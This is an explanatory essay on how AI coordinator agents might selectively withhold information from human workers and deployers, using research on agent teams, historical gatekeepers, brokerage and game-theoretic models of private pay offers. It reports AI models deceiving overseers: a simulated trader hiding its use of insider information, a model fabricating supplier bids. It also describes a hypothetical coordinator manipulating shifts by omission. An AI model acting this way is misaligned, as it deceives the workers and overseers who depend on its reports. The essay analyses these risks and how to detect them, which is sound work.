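# Selective information sharing by AI agents that coordinate human teams

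## What an AI coordinator knows that its workers do not

A coordinator is a person or system that assigns tasks to several workers and passes information among them. Foremen, editors and project managers have long done this work, and firms now also give it to AI agents. These are programs built on large language models that can read reports, write instructions and act on their own, for instance by sending a message or changing a schedule. The deployer is the firm or person that puts the agent to work and sets its goals. For example, a language-model agent named Luna manages a shop called Andon Market. Uber's dispatch system, which is older, controls what drivers can see about a trip.

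Any coordinator, human or machine, practises selective disclosure, which means that it tells some people, or tells them at some times, only part of what it knows. If it shared everything with everyone, the team would have too little time left for its work. But people decide on the basis of what they know, so controlling what they know gives a coordinator influence over their decisions, which is called informational power. It is hard to say when ordinary filtering turns into something that the workers, or the deployer, would object to if they could see it.

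### The coordinator's job

Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) propose an "Autonomous Manager Agent" in *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*. In their example, a person requests an updated quarterly report for a client. The agent splits the request into tasks and draws a graph showing which tasks must wait for others. It assigns each task to a human or AI worker with suitable skills, then collects and checks the results. If a task fails its check, the agent stops the run and works out another way to finish. It keeps the person informed, but they no longer approve each step.

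Between tasks, the agent has to decide how much of the last worker's output to pass to the next worker, and how to word it. Under the proposal, it can read any task's output and the conversation about it, and rewrite another worker's instructions. It can also message everyone or one person. A private channel is a line between the coordinator and one worker or group that the others cannot read.

Masters and colleagues also give a mathematical model, a "partially observable stochastic game", in which several players act on a shared situation that each sees only in part. The manager agent sees the high-level task graph, the data on workers and the chat history. A worker may see only the details of her own tasks, the messages she has sent or received, and the things she has made, though some roles allow a wider view. The agent may also not know what the client really prefers, or what a document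 contains until it opens it. Still, whatever anyone's motives, the design creates an information asymmetry, meaning that one party knows things relevant to a shared decision that another does not.

Masters and colleagues tested GPT-5 as the manager of twenty simulated projects with simulated human workers. When it chose its actions step by step, it scored an average of 0.31 out of 1 for reaching the goal. A version that assigned all the tasks at the start and then left the workers alone scored 0.50. GPT-5 has had several successors since, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems. Its differences from the older GPT-4.1 may persist in newer models. GPT-5 sent fewer messages (213 against 509) and broke tasks into smaller ones far more often (217 times against 15). If stronger models keep managing this way, workers will learn about a project mostly from the tasks they receive and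 less from what the manager tells them.

Later work takes the idea further. *Human Tool* (2026) has an AI lead the work and call on people much as it would call on software. *Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) makes language models managers and gives them estimates of how accurately a human and an AI would each do a task and how much the human would enjoy it.

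### Ten links in place of forty-five

Ten workers who all deal with one another directly have 45 links between them (10 × 9 / 2, since each link joins two workers). A coordinator needs ten links to reach them all. With a hundred workers, the figures are 4,950 and 100.

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave programming jobs to teams of up to five AI agents. Teams with tasks assigned in advance finished a median 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, though they waited longer for their slowest member than teams that divided the work among themselves. The self-organized teams were slower than a single agent, at a median 0.88 times its speed. They also sent more messages and failed more tests (a median of 19 against 4). These results are a good reason to have a coordinator, but they support central assignment more directly than central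 control of information, because the experiment compared fixed assignments with free ones and had no live go-between carrying messages.

The coordinator is therefore on all ten lines, while each worker is on only one. A worker who wants to check what she has heard needs lateral communication, which is contact with other workers that does not pass through the coordinator. She would have to use one of the 45 links between workers that the arrangement made unnecessary.

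Leavitt (1949), in *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance*, tested how having a central member in a communication network affects a group. Students sat five to a table, separated by partitions, and passed written notes through slots. Each had a card of symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that all five cards shared. In the "wheel", four people could write only to the fifth; in the "circle", each could write to two neighbours. Solving the problem takes at least eight notes, four to bring the facts to one person and four to send out the answer. Every wheel group achieved this minimum on its best trial, while the circle groups averaged nearly 20 notes on theirs. All 23 wheel members who named a leader chose the person in the centre, though nobody had appointed that person. Wheel members also enjoyed their jobs less, with a rating of 47 out of 100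 against 66 in the circle.

### Whose agent is it?

Economists' standard account of delegation under unequal knowledge is the principal-agent problem. One party (the principal) hands a job to another (the agent), who may want something different and whose knowledge or conduct the principal cannot easily observe. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) describes two textbook forms of the problem. One is hidden information, as when the seller of a used car knows whether it is sound and the buyer does not. The other is hidden action, as when an employee on a fixed wage can slack off where the employer cannot see. The gap between what the principal intended and what it gets is called "agency loss". Unequal knowledge alone does not cause this loss, because the principal can safely know less than an agent that shares its goals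 and reports truthfully.

An AI coordinator is the deployer's agent and the workers' boss. The deployer has the usual worries about an agent. Both the coordinator and the workers have private information. A worker knows how hard she worked, as in the textbook account, but the coordinator knows what the work is for, which that account leaves out.

If the coordinator hides from the workers exactly what the deployer wants hidden, there is no agency loss, because the deployer is the principal and got what it wanted. Agency loss does not include what the workers lose. The principal-agent problem alone therefore cannot explain why workers should worry about the coordinator, though it can explain why the deployer should.

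### Three patterns

Suppose a furniture maker plans to close a depot and gives the preparations to an AI coordinator. The coordinator asks Ana to list the break clauses in some leases, Ben to estimate delivery times from a site forty miles away, and Chloe to update the template for redundancy letters. Each task is sensible, but none of the three workers can tell from their own task that the depot is closing. Dividing knowledge of a project so that each worker has only part of it is called partitioning.

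The coordinator also needs people on Saturdays. The day shift and the night shift have each told it, over private channels, that they would work Saturdays for a bonus. It truthfully tells each shift that the other is willing to work Saturdays, but leaves out the bonus. Each shift, afraid of losing the hours, agrees at the ordinary rate. The coordinator has played the shifts against each other, and a single conversation between them would have revealed that both had asked for a bonus.

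A month later, the operations director cannot tell how far the closure has got without asking the coordinator, because no person knows more than a small part of it. Informational power has become concentrated in the coordinator, which can happen without anyone intending it.

Sociologists call a person in this position a broker, someone who connects people or groups that have no direct link to each other. *The Network Structure of Social Capital* (Burt, 2000) compares two people, James and Robert, who have equally many contacts. James's contacts are all in one group, while Robert's extend into two more, and almost half of the indirect connections in the network run through him. Robert hears things earlier and can present himself differently to each contact because they do not meet. Burt uses an old term for someone who profits this way, *tertius gaudens* (the third who benefits). A textbook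 chapter, *Structural Holes and Brokerage*, also describes the *tertius iungens* (the third who joins), who introduces the parties to one another. Both start from the same place in the network, so a central position is not evidence of misuse.

### When the facts lie in different heads

The coordinator's position matters most when no single worker has enough information to get the answer right. Psychologists study this with a group task called the hidden profile, in which members can find the best answer only by combining facts that each of them alone holds. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) credits the design to the psychologists Stasser and Titus.

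Suppose three colleagues must choose between two suppliers, Alder and Birch. All three know that Alder is cheaper and nearer. Each also knows one advantage of Birch that the others do not. The first knows that Birch delivers faster, the second that it gives a longer guarantee, and the third that it can double an order at short notice. If every point counts equally, each person sees two points for Alder and one for Birch, so all three vote for Alder. If they pooled what they know, they would have three points for Birch and two for Alder.

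Talking does not reliably fix this. A meta-analysis cited in *Consilience* (2026) found that groups spend much more of their discussion on facts everybody has than on facts only one member has, and that they find the right answer less often than groups whose members all start with full information. A coordinator that has heard from all three colleagues can correct the mistake with one message, or leave them confident and wrong by passing nothing on. *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (2025) gives this job to a human leader, who gathers facts from three followers and then decides.

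### Design, choice or error

A worker may lack a fact she needed because the deployer designed the system to withhold it, because the AI chose to withhold it in pursuit of a goal, or because it was forgotten or lost in a poor summary. She cannot tell which happened, because in every case she receives no message.

When people deliberately design a gap between what the coordinator knows and what its workers know, there is evidence of it outside the model, in the system's instructions, its access settings or the minutes of a meeting. Such gaps also tend to affect everyone in the same role in the same way, and to remain when the deployer replaces the model.

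Showing that an AI deliberately withheld a fact requires evidence that it had the fact, that no instruction told it to withhold the fact, and that withholding it served the AI's goal. The most direct evidence is the system's private reasoning, compared with the report it gave a person. *When Agents Collude* (2026) gives an example from a simulated trading firm, where a small model reasoned about "tactfully omitting any reference to insider information" and then told its manager that it had relied on public data. Results such as profit are weaker evidence. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 set a profit record in a simulated vending business while it fabricated supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The profit is consistent with a deliberate choice, but models also make things up by mistake. One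 could test this by running the same system with a different goal and checking whether its omissions change.

Even a coordinator's private reasoning needs careful reading because, as Rauba and colleagues point out, a model's written reasoning is not always a faithful account of how it reached its answer. An incriminating trace is therefore good evidence that the coordinator withheld information on purpose, but an innocent one is only weak evidence that it did not. Deliberate omissions can also be hard to spot, because equivocation can look just like a bad summary. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026), AI agents played 1,100 games of *Among Us*, in which hidden impostors try to escape detection, and deceived mostly by equivocation and seldom by outright lies.

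Bad summaries are common. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes agents "failing incompetently" from those that "fail competently" by pursuing goals of their own, and attributes many of the failures it covers to unreliability. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reviews a study of AI teams that lists memory lapses among fourteen kinds of failure. People make similar mistakes. One of Leavitt's wheel groups was slowed for several trials because the man in the centre apparently mistook his colleagues' raw information for finished answers and sent it back to them, which helped nobody. Error is the more likely cause if the lost facts include some that the coordinator needed for its own goal, or if fewer go missing when the material is shorter.

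The causes can also combine. A deployer that demands profit and sets no rule about disclosure gives the AI coordinator a reason to keep some information from workers, even though the deployer did not design any particular gap.

### Good reasons to keep quiet

A coordinator that knows why a colleague is on sick leave should keep the reason to itself. Masters and colleagues warn that a manager agent's access to conversations and documents could expose personal or proprietary information, and that employees and outside contractors may need different protection. Passwords and plans for an unannounced merger are also more secure when few people know them. Overload is another reason to share less. In experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, self-organising teams had more rounds in which agents exchanged messages but completed nothing.

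Another reason to withhold information is to keep workers' judgements independent. Interviewers who compare notes before scoring a candidate don't give independent scores. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied 3,211 failed discussions among AI agents and found that many errors emerged in the second round, when the agents first saw one another's answers. Premature agreement appeared in 71% of failed discussions and 20% of successful ones. This reason justifies withholding answers only until everyone has given one. After that, the same study supports sharing them, because correct minority answers were often lost unintentionally.

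In most of these cases the coordinator can admit that it is withholding something and say why. An interviewer does not mind being told that she will see her colleagues' scores on Friday. The Saturday trick, however, would stop working if the coordinator admitted to withholding something. Security is more difficult because sometimes even the existence of a secret has to be hidden. The furniture maker might have fair grounds to keep its closure quiet for a few weeks, but a year of secrecy would be harder to justify.

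### Five questions for any case

1. Who knew what, and when? The answer has to cover the deployer as well as the coordinator and the workers, since a deployer can be as much in the dark as its staff.
2. What caused the gap: the deployer's design, the AI's choice, or error?
3. Could the workers compare notes? A rule against it, a lack of contact details and a simple lack of time all have the same effect.
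4. Who gained from the gap, and did anyone lose by it?
5. How did it come to light? Workers may have talked, a researcher may have read the logs, or a court may have ordered the records opened. Gaps that nobody found are missing from the evidence, so the known cases lean towards those that leaked and those that an experimenter set up on purpose.

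## Two human precedents: Pettigrew's gatekeeper and Roosevelt's rival aides

In the 1960s a British manager controlled what his directors heard about the computers they were going to buy. Franklin Roosevelt, US president from 1933 to 1945, kept his aides unsure of what the others were doing and of what he already knew. A coordinator placed between a deployer and its workers could withhold information from those above it, as the manager did, and from those below it, as Roosevelt did.

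### The manager between the programmers and the board

In *The Politics of Organizational Decision-Making*, Pettigrew (1973) followed a firm he called Brian Michaels, which made four decisions to buy computers between 1957 and 1968. Several manufacturers competed for a contract that eventually reached £3.5 million. The directors made the final decisions but could not easily judge a computer themselves. The firm's experts were its systems analysts, who worked out what the business needed a computer to do, and its programmers, who wrote its instructions. The two groups had a history of conflict.

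Jim Kenny, who ran the department that housed both groups, stood between these experts and the board, and between the firm and the manufacturers. In *Information Control as a Power Resource* (1972), Pettigrew calls a person in this position a gatekeeper. Kenny, the analysts' manager and the programmers' manager each had their own favourite among the bidders. Without inventing anything, Kenny could pass the directors good news about the manufacturer he wanted and bad news about the ones his colleagues wanted. The board chose the manufacturer Kenny wanted.

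Pettigrew worked inside Kenny's department as a participant observer, joining in its daily life while he studied it. He combined interviews, which are "reactive" because people may adjust what they say when they know a researcher is listening, with files, which are "unobtrusive" because they were written for other readers. From the files he could count how often the papers that reached the board mentioned each manufacturer, and whether they did so favourably. He also traced who had contact with whom, and found that some manufacturers had much better access than others to influential people and knew more about how the firm worked. Such knowledge matters because a bidder that does not know who makes the decision can waste its best arguments on the wrong person.

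A count of favourable mentions does not prove bias, since Kenny's preferred machine may have been the best one. Comparing what his staff told him with what he told the directors would show whether he was biased. If the analysts had reported three faults in a machine and the directors had heard of none, the machine's quality could not explain the difference. The same comparison would work for any coordinator whose incoming and outgoing messages have been kept.

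Pettigrew thought that a gatekeeper could filter information more freely when a company was buying an unfamiliar technology than when it was making a routine purchase. Directors choosing a fleet of vans could have checked a manager's report against prices, past experience and what they saw for themselves, but directors choosing a computer had only the report to go on.

Clark (1978), in *Theorising organisational power and politics*, objects that Pettigrew treats the directors as a neutral body that the managers lobby, when the directors may have been playing politics too. Kenny had a supporter named Brewster, and Clark suggests that their relationship could itself count as political. If someone senior already wanted what Kenny wanted, the filtered reports may have done less to change the decision than to justify it afterwards. Clark also suspects that Pettigrew put three managers at the centre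 of events partly because he sat near them, and might have found just as much manoeuvring among the directors if he had sat with them. These objections weaken the inference that filtering won Kenny the contract, but not the evidence that he filtered what the board heard.

Kenny benefited from uncertainty that came with the new technology, but other people have created uncertainty deliberately. The French sociologist Michel Crozier studied factories where only the maintenance workers could deal with a broken machine. According to the sociologist Charles Perrow, in a passage quoted in *Power within organizations* (2012), these workers took information that would have made their work more predictable out of the files, and kept other information from the machine operators and engineers. In the twelve firms Perrow himself studied, sales departments had more power than their contribution seemed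 to warrant. He argued that a department that has gained power can, over ten or fifteen years, keep up "a fiction of uncertainty" or steer the firm towards problems that only it understands.

Gatekeepers are still often useful. Tushman and Katz studied people in a research and development organisation who kept up with the outside world on behalf of their colleagues. These gatekeepers seem to have helped colleagues with more local contacts to communicate externally themselves, whereas someone in Kenny's position had little reason to help the directors manage without him. Development projects did better with a gatekeeper, because many of their problems were peculiar to the firm and someone had to translate. Direct contact worked better for research projects, whose members already shared a language with scientists elsewhere.

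### Roosevelt's competing informants

Like Kenny's directors, but on a far larger scale, Roosevelt relied on people with a stake in his decisions for almost everything he knew about his government. In *The Coming of the New Deal* (1959), Arthur Schlesinger describes Roosevelt's solution as a "competitive theory of administration". Roosevelt gave people incomplete authority and overlapping responsibilities, so they had to bring their disputes to him. He then learned the facts that each side would have preferred to leave out.

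Public works are the best-known example. Harold Ickes, the interior secretary, ran the Public Works Administration, which built dams, bridges and other large projects, and he worked carefully and slowly. Harry Hopkins ran the Works Progress Administration, which was meant to put unemployed people to work quickly. Both agencies built things and wanted the same relief money, so each man had good reason to tell the president what was wrong with the other's programme.

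Roosevelt gathered information in a similar way. Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in Truman's White House, quotes one of the aides in *Presidential Power* (1960). Roosevelt would ask the aide to look into something complicated. When the aide reported back after days of hard work, the president would already know what he had found, along with something he had missed. Roosevelt usually did not say where he had heard it. After one or two such meetings, the aide recalled, "you got damn careful about your information." Roosevelt's sources also included his wife Eleanor, who travelled widely and reported what she saw, as well as letters from the public, newspapers and friends outside government.

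Roosevelt's technique depended on his aides not knowing which facts he could check, so they had to be careful about all of them. His secrecy therefore made them more honest with him, whereas Kenny's secrecy had the opposite effect for his board.

Neustadt argues more broadly that a president needs concrete details and cannot depend on other people's summaries, which leave out whatever their writers thought unimportant or awkward. He contrasts Roosevelt with Eisenhower, who relied on an orderly staff to summarize information and who, in Neustadt's view, was often the last person in his office to learn the details. Later historians have judged Eisenhower more favorably. In *The Hidden-Hand Presidency* (1982), Fred Greenstein used Eisenhower's private papers to argue that he was much better informed and more active than he appeared.

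Roosevelt's overlapping assignments had two people doing work that one could have done, and the rivals spent a good deal of energy fighting. In 1943 Vice President Henry Wallace, who headed the Board of Economic Warfare, quarrelled publicly with Jesse Jones, the commerce secretary, whose lending agencies paid for the board's overseas purchases. Roosevelt abolished the board in the middle of the war. Henry Stimson, his secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Roosevelt was "the poorest administrator I have ever worked under". Richard Tanner Johnson, who compared presidents' methods in *Managing the White House* (1974), wrote that the competitive style takes much of the leader's time and wears out the staff. It can also give the leader worse information, because a rival who wants to win an argument will slant his evidence.

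This secrecy also created mistrust. In 1942 Roosevelt told his treasury secretary, Henry Morgenthau, that he was a juggler who never let his right hand know what his left hand was doing. An aide who heard that would have to wonder what Roosevelt was keeping from him.

It is hard to say whether Roosevelt's method was worthwhile, because Schlesinger and Neustadt both admired him and we can't see how he would have done with clear lines of authority. Some of the overlap may also have come from haste, or from his dislike of firing people, and been explained as a method only later. The argument against depending on a single source still seems sound. If one of the directors at Brian Michaels had asked the head of the programmers what he thought of the bids, Kenny's filter would have been much weaker, and one conversation takes far less effort than running a second public works agency.

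### The third who profits

Roosevelt was in a position that the German sociologist Georg Simmel had analysed in 1908. Simmel observed that a relationship between two people changes completely when a third arrives, because the third can use the division between the other two. He called a third party who benefits from a division without having caused it the *tertius gaudens*, as when a customer profits from the rivalry between two shops. He used *divide et impera* (divide and rule) for a third party who produces the division on purpose. His example was the Incas, who split a newly conquered tribe into two roughly equal halves and put a supervisor over each, giving the two supervisors slightly different ranks. The difference was too small to settle who was in charge, so the supervisors kept competing with each other and did not combine against the Incas.

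Ronald Burt gave researchers a way to measure the idea of the third who benefits. He calls the gap that a broker bridges a structural hole. His measure, "network constraint", is low when someone's contacts do not know one another. For each contact, researchers add the share of the person's network time that goes to that contact directly and the share that leads there indirectly through other contacts, then square the total. The person's network constraint is the sum of these squares.

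Suppose Dana has three contacts and divides her time equally among them. If none of them knows the others, each contributes (1/3)², and her constraint is 3 × 1/9, or 0.33. Now suppose that all three also know one another and divide their time equally too. Each contact then has a direct share of 1/3 and two indirect routes worth 1/3 × 1/3 each, for a total of 5/9, so Dana's constraint rises to 3 × (5/9)², or 0.93. She has as many contacts as before, but the other two could now tell each contact almost everything she could.

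In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (2004), Burt applied the measure to the 673 managers who ran the supply chain of a large American electronics company. He asked them whom they discussed their work with, and what one thing they would change to improve the supply chain. Senior managers rated the answers, and Burt's analysis did not rely on the raters' own place in the networks. Managers whose networks spanned structural holes were more likely to offer an idea, and their ideas were rated higher and dismissed less often. They also tended to have higher pay, better evaluations and more promotions.

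Burt's explanation for these results is that people in the same group come to think alike, so someone who deals with several groups sees options that each of them has missed. A broker can have that advantage without misleading anyone, so the results are not evidence that playing people off against one another works. The study also measured managers at only one point in time, and able managers may attract wider networks as well as benefit from them. The company itself gained little from its brokers' ideas, because managers mostly discussed them with close colleagues and the ideas seldom reached the parts of the firm that could have used them.

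David Obstfeld (2005) studied people who introduce their contacts to one another instead of keeping them apart. For *Social Networks, the Tertius Iungens Orientation, and Involvement in Innovation*, he observed and then surveyed the engineering division of a car manufacturer. The survey measured, among other things, how much people made a habit of introducing colleagues who might have a common interest. Those who did so more were more involved in innovation, as were people in dense networks, where most contacts know one another. A dense network is a handicap on Burt's measure. Here too the cause could run the other way, because somebody working on a new product has to introduce a lot of people.

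Obstfeld reconciles the two findings by separating having an idea from getting it done. Scattered contacts are a good source of ideas, but a new gearbox needs engineers, buyers and factory managers to agree with one another, and they can hardly do that through one person. Lee Fleming, Santiago Mingo and David Chen (2007) similarly found in patent records that inventors who brokered between collaborators were more likely to produce new combinations of technologies, but other people were less likely to use those combinations. Whether brokering helps the broker also depends on culture. Zhixing Xiao and Anne Tsui (2007) found that brokers' careers suffered in Chinese high-tech firms, most of all in those that expected strong mutual commitment. People there did better by bringing their contacts together.

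So keeping people apart seems to benefit the broker when the reward goes to one person, such as a promotion or a better price, and the others don't need to act together. It benefits the broker less when the work depends on their cooperation. None of these studies measured deception, and a broker's pay rise is not a measure of what the firm gained.

### How to keep people from combining

Burt's brokers found their structural holes already there. Eric Posner, Kathryn Spier and Adrian Vermeule, in *Divide and Conquer* (2010), consider a single party who deliberately exploits a group's trouble in acting together. They use two standard models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The tactics they discuss include:

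- stopping the members from communicating, or making it costly;
- giving each member reasons to distrust the others;
- rewarding or punishing some members and not others, for instance with a private offer of pay.

One of the models is the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each will go after the stag only if he trusts the other to do the same. The day and night shifts that wanted a bonus for Saturday work were in this situation. Suppose that holding out for the bonus is worth 3 to a shift if both hold out and 0 if it does so alone, while accepting the ordinary rate is worth 2 whatever the other shift does. If a shift thinks that the other will hold out with probability *p*, holding out is worth 3*p* on average, which is better than accepting only when *p* is above two-thirds. The coordinator can therefore get a shift to accept by lowering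 its confidence from 80% to 60%, without persuading it that the other shift has given in.

The other model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each member would gain today by betraying the others but would lose their later cooperation if they found out. Suppose two contractors have agreed not to undercut each other. Each earns 3 a month by keeping the agreement. A contractor who undercuts earns 5 a month until the other notices, and from then on both earn 1. If each values next month's income at 80% of this month's, keeping the agreement forever is worth 3 ÷ 0.2, or 15. Undercutting is worth 9 if the other contractor notices at once (5 now and the equivalent of 4 afterwards), but about 19 if the chance of being noticed is one in ten each month. Once that chance falls below one in four, undercutting is worth more than keeping the agreement. A go-between who hides each contractor's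 prices from the other can therefore break the agreement without criticizing either of them.

Whether dividing people is harmful depends on the agreement it disrupts. Contractors who fix prices cheat their customers, so competition authorities try to divide them by offering leniency to the first to confess. But the law often protects workers who combine to ask for better pay. For example, American employers with a recognised union may not bypass it and bargain with its members individually. Posner and colleagues therefore treat divide and conquer as a family of tactics that can help or harm society.

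### What used to get in the way

All of this is hard work for a person. Roosevelt had to see the rivals himself, remember what each had told him and settle their quarrels, and Johnson listed the demand on the leader's time among the method's main drawbacks. Software removes most of that limit because a language model can run hundreds of conversations at once. Cicero, an AI built to play the board game Diplomacy, negotiated privately with six rivals in the same game.

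Memory limits a human manipulator even more. Someone who tells ten people ten different stories has to keep all 45 pairs of listeners from noticing a contradiction, and one slip can expose the manipulation. A program can store every message it has sent and search them before writing the next one. This helps only if it does search, and searches well, because AI agents also lose track of what they were told. Honest coordinators need the same record, so keeping one is little evidence of an intent to manipulate.

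Gossip can also weaken a gatekeeper's control over information. Keith Davis, who studied the office grapevine at an American manufacturer in the early 1950s, reported that when a manager's wife had a baby at eleven one night, nearly half of the management had heard by two the next afternoon. A deployer can use software to organise work among people who never share a workplace and may not know one another's names, which gives them fewer chances to gossip. Where workers do sit together, gossip would weaken an AI coordinator's control as it would have weakened Kenny's.

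Leaks limit selective information sharing, and software can both weaken and strengthen that limit. Human schemers usually need helpers, and helpers talk or keep diaries. Much of what historians know about Roosevelt's methods comes from aides such as Ickes, Morgenthau and Stimson, who wrote down what he had told them, often while they were still annoyed about it. An AI coordinator can work without helpers, but it usually sends its private messages in writing, and the system that carries them can keep copies. Pettigrew needed years inside a firm to reconstruct what Kenny's board had been told. With full logs, an investigator could do the same for an AI coordinator in an afternoon, provided that the deployer kept the logs and gave her access.

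## Two economic models of what withholding gains a firm

An economist with a mathematical model can change what people know, hold everything else fixed and compare the results, which historians of Roosevelt cannot do. Economists call this kind of work information design, the study of what a party that controls information should reveal when other people will act on it. That party picks a rule for what to reveal before it learns the facts, and the people it informs know the rule.

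Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), illustrated the idea with a prosecutor and a judge. Three defendants in ten are guilty, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. With no evidence she acquits everyone, and with a perfect investigation she convicts the 30 in every 100 who are guilty. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Of every 100 defendants, it flags 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is therefore as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge convicts all 60. The prosecutor gains these extra convictions by making the evidence less precise, without lying, even though the judge knows how the investigation works and reasons correctly.

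A firm can do something similar with its workers, either by hiding what it has offered their colleagues or by telling them only imprecisely what it knows about the project.

### Private pay offers

*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) models a project with several tasks, one per worker, that succeeds only if every task succeeds. The firm sees whether the project succeeded but not who worked, so it can only offer a bonus for success. It wants to pay as little as possible while making certain that everyone works.

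Suppose there are two workers, Ruth and Sam, and that making an effort costs each of them 1. The project succeeds with a chance of 0.8 if both work, 0.4 if one works and 0.2 if neither does. Ruth's effort therefore adds 0.4 to the chance of success if Sam works, but only 0.2 if he shirks. If the firm offers each of them a bonus of 2.5, Ruth can expect the following:

| | Sam works | Sam shirks |
|---|---|---|
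| Ruth works | 0.8 × 2.5 − 1 = 1 | 0.4 × 2.5 − 1 = 0 |
| Ruth shirks | 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 | 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5 |

If Sam works, Ruth is indifferent between working and shirking, so a penny more would make her work. (Every bonus in this example needs that extra penny.) But if she expects him to shirk, she does better by shirking too. The same is true for Sam, so there are two stable outcomes, one where both work and one where both shirk. Each is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. Ruth and Sam are in a stag hunt, like the day and night shifts that wanted a Saturday bonus, but this time the firm wants the workers to act together.

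To rule out joint shirking, the firm has to make at least one of them willing to work whatever the other does. Ruth's effort adds only 0.2 if Sam shirks, so she needs a bonus of 5. Sam, who can see her offer and knows that she will work, needs only 2.5. The bonuses total 7.5, and Ruth gets twice as much as Sam even though the two workers are identical. Winter proved that when efforts reinforce each other in this way, the cheapest public offers always treat identical workers unequally. Bonuses can also differ widely when effort costs are almost the same. In 2024 lecture slides on the model, Winter gives three workers effort costs of 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002, and the best bonuses are about 8, 4 and 2.

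Winter assumed that everyone sees everyone's offer. Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport (2021), in *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations*, let the firm make its offers privately, which brings the total down towards 6.67. Their two-worker scheme is easiest to picture with numbered cards. The firm secretly picks a number from 1 to 100. It tosses a coin to decide which worker gets a card with that number, and gives the other a card with the next number up. Each worker sees only their own card, which fixes their bonus:

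- card 1 carries a bonus of 5;
- cards 2 to 100 carry a bonus of 3.33;
- card 101 carries a bonus of 2.5.

Whoever holds card 1 will work regardless. If Ruth holds card 2, Sam is equally likely to have card 1 or card 3. He would work with card 1, so the chance that he works is at least a half, even if he would shirk with card 3. Ruth's effort therefore adds at least 0.3 to the chance of success (half of 0.4 plus half of 0.2), and 0.3 × 3.33 covers her cost of 1, so she works. Someone with card 3 can then count on a colleague with card 2 to work, and the same argument applies to each card up to 100. The holder of card 101 knows that the other has card 100 and will work, so 2.5 is enough. Joint shirking is no longer possible with any pair of cards.

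If the firm picks from *n* numbers, the bonuses total 6.67 + 0.83/*n* on average. With only one number, the cards are always 1 and 2, the bonuses are 5 and 2.5, and the scheme is the same as Winter's. With two numbers the average is 7.08, and with a hundred it is about 6.68. By using more numbers, the firm can get as close to 6.67 as it likes, and Halac and colleagues prove that no private offers of this kind can guarantee effort for less. In their own example, the project is certain to succeed when both people work. The figures here come from that example, with a shirker's chance of finishing the task set to one half and every chance of success multiplied by 0.8.

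The firm saves money because a worker's early gains in confidence reduce the bonus she needs by more than later gains do. If Ruth thinks that Sam will work with probability *q*, she needs a bonus of 1/(0.2 + 0.2*q*). That is 5 when *q* is zero, 3.33 when it is a half and 2.5 when it is one. Raising her confidence from zero to a half therefore saves the firm 1.67, while raising it from a half to one saves only 0.83. The firm would like both workers to be confident, but one of them always has the lower card and has to be willing to go first. Since the firm cannot remove the doubt, it does best to split it evenly. Two half-confident workers cost 6.67 in total, while one confident and one unconfident worker cost 7.5.

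Both workers know that they will both work, because the argument rules out every other outcome. But neither knows her rank, meaning which of them has the lower card. That uncertainty matters because the bonus has to be large enough to persuade a worker before she can count on her colleague to work.

The firm pays only when the project succeeds, so with both people working its expected bill falls from 6 to 5.33. The workers together lose the same 0.67, although the one who would have received 2.5 under public offers is better off. Halac and colleagues add that workers who dislike risk could gain overall from private offers, because nearly everyone then gets the same pay. They also warn that transparency rules meant to reduce unequal pay could backfire, because the cheapest public offers treat identical workers unequally and the cheapest private ones do not. This warning applies only if the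 inequality comes from the need to motivate a team.

Private offers help only if the workers' efforts reinforce each other. If each extra worker adds less than the one before, the firm has to pay each of them enough to work when everyone else is working, and uncertainty about rank saves the firm nothing. The workers also have to be fairly similar. Under Halac and colleagues' conditions, uncertainty benefits the firm in this example as long as one person's effort costs less than four times as much as the other's. Above that ratio, the firm does better to assure the worker with the higher cost that the other will work.

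The scheme also fails if workers can show each other their offers. If Ruth and Sam hold cards 50 and 51 and reveal them to each other, each sees that the other has been offered only 3.33. If Sam shirked, Ruth would expect 0.67 from shirking and 0.33 from working, so joint shirking is possible again. In general, if workers can prove to one another what the firm offered them, the firm can no longer count on doing better than it would with public offers. Nor could a worker safely refuse to show her offer, because her colleagues could assume the worst about it. Halac and colleagues suggest that this may be why many American employers forbid staff to discuss pay, although federal law gives most private-sector employees the right to do so.

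Communication between workers can also save the firm money, depending on what they talk about. With bonuses of 2.5 each, Ruth and Sam would each expect 1 if both worked and 0.5 if both shirked, so both would prefer working together to shirking together. Winter showed that these low, equal bonuses are enough if workers can agree on a plan. The total is then 5, which is less than the firm can get it down to through secrecy. By paying 6.67 or 7.5 instead, the firm in effect insures itself against its workers not trusting one another.

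*Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (Yuan, 2026) describes a method that gets close to 5 without such an agreement and with every offer public. In our example, the firm publicly gives Ruth a choice. She can accept 2.60 each for herself and Sam, or claim 5.15 for herself and leave Sam with nothing. If she claims the 5.15, Sam will shirk, and she can expect 0.4 × 5.15 − 1, or 1.06, by working alone. If she accepts the equal deal and then shirks, she can expect at most 0.4 × 2.60, or 1.04. So if she turns down the 5.15, Sam can infer that she intends to work. He then works too, and the equal deal brings her 0.8 × 2.60 − 1, or 1.08, so she prefers it. The reasoning is sound, but Sam has to trust that Ruth noticed a difference of 0.02 before he decides to work. Still, the method shows that secrecy saves money only in comparison with simple public bonuses, and that a firm willing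 to use a more elaborate public contract might not need secrecy.

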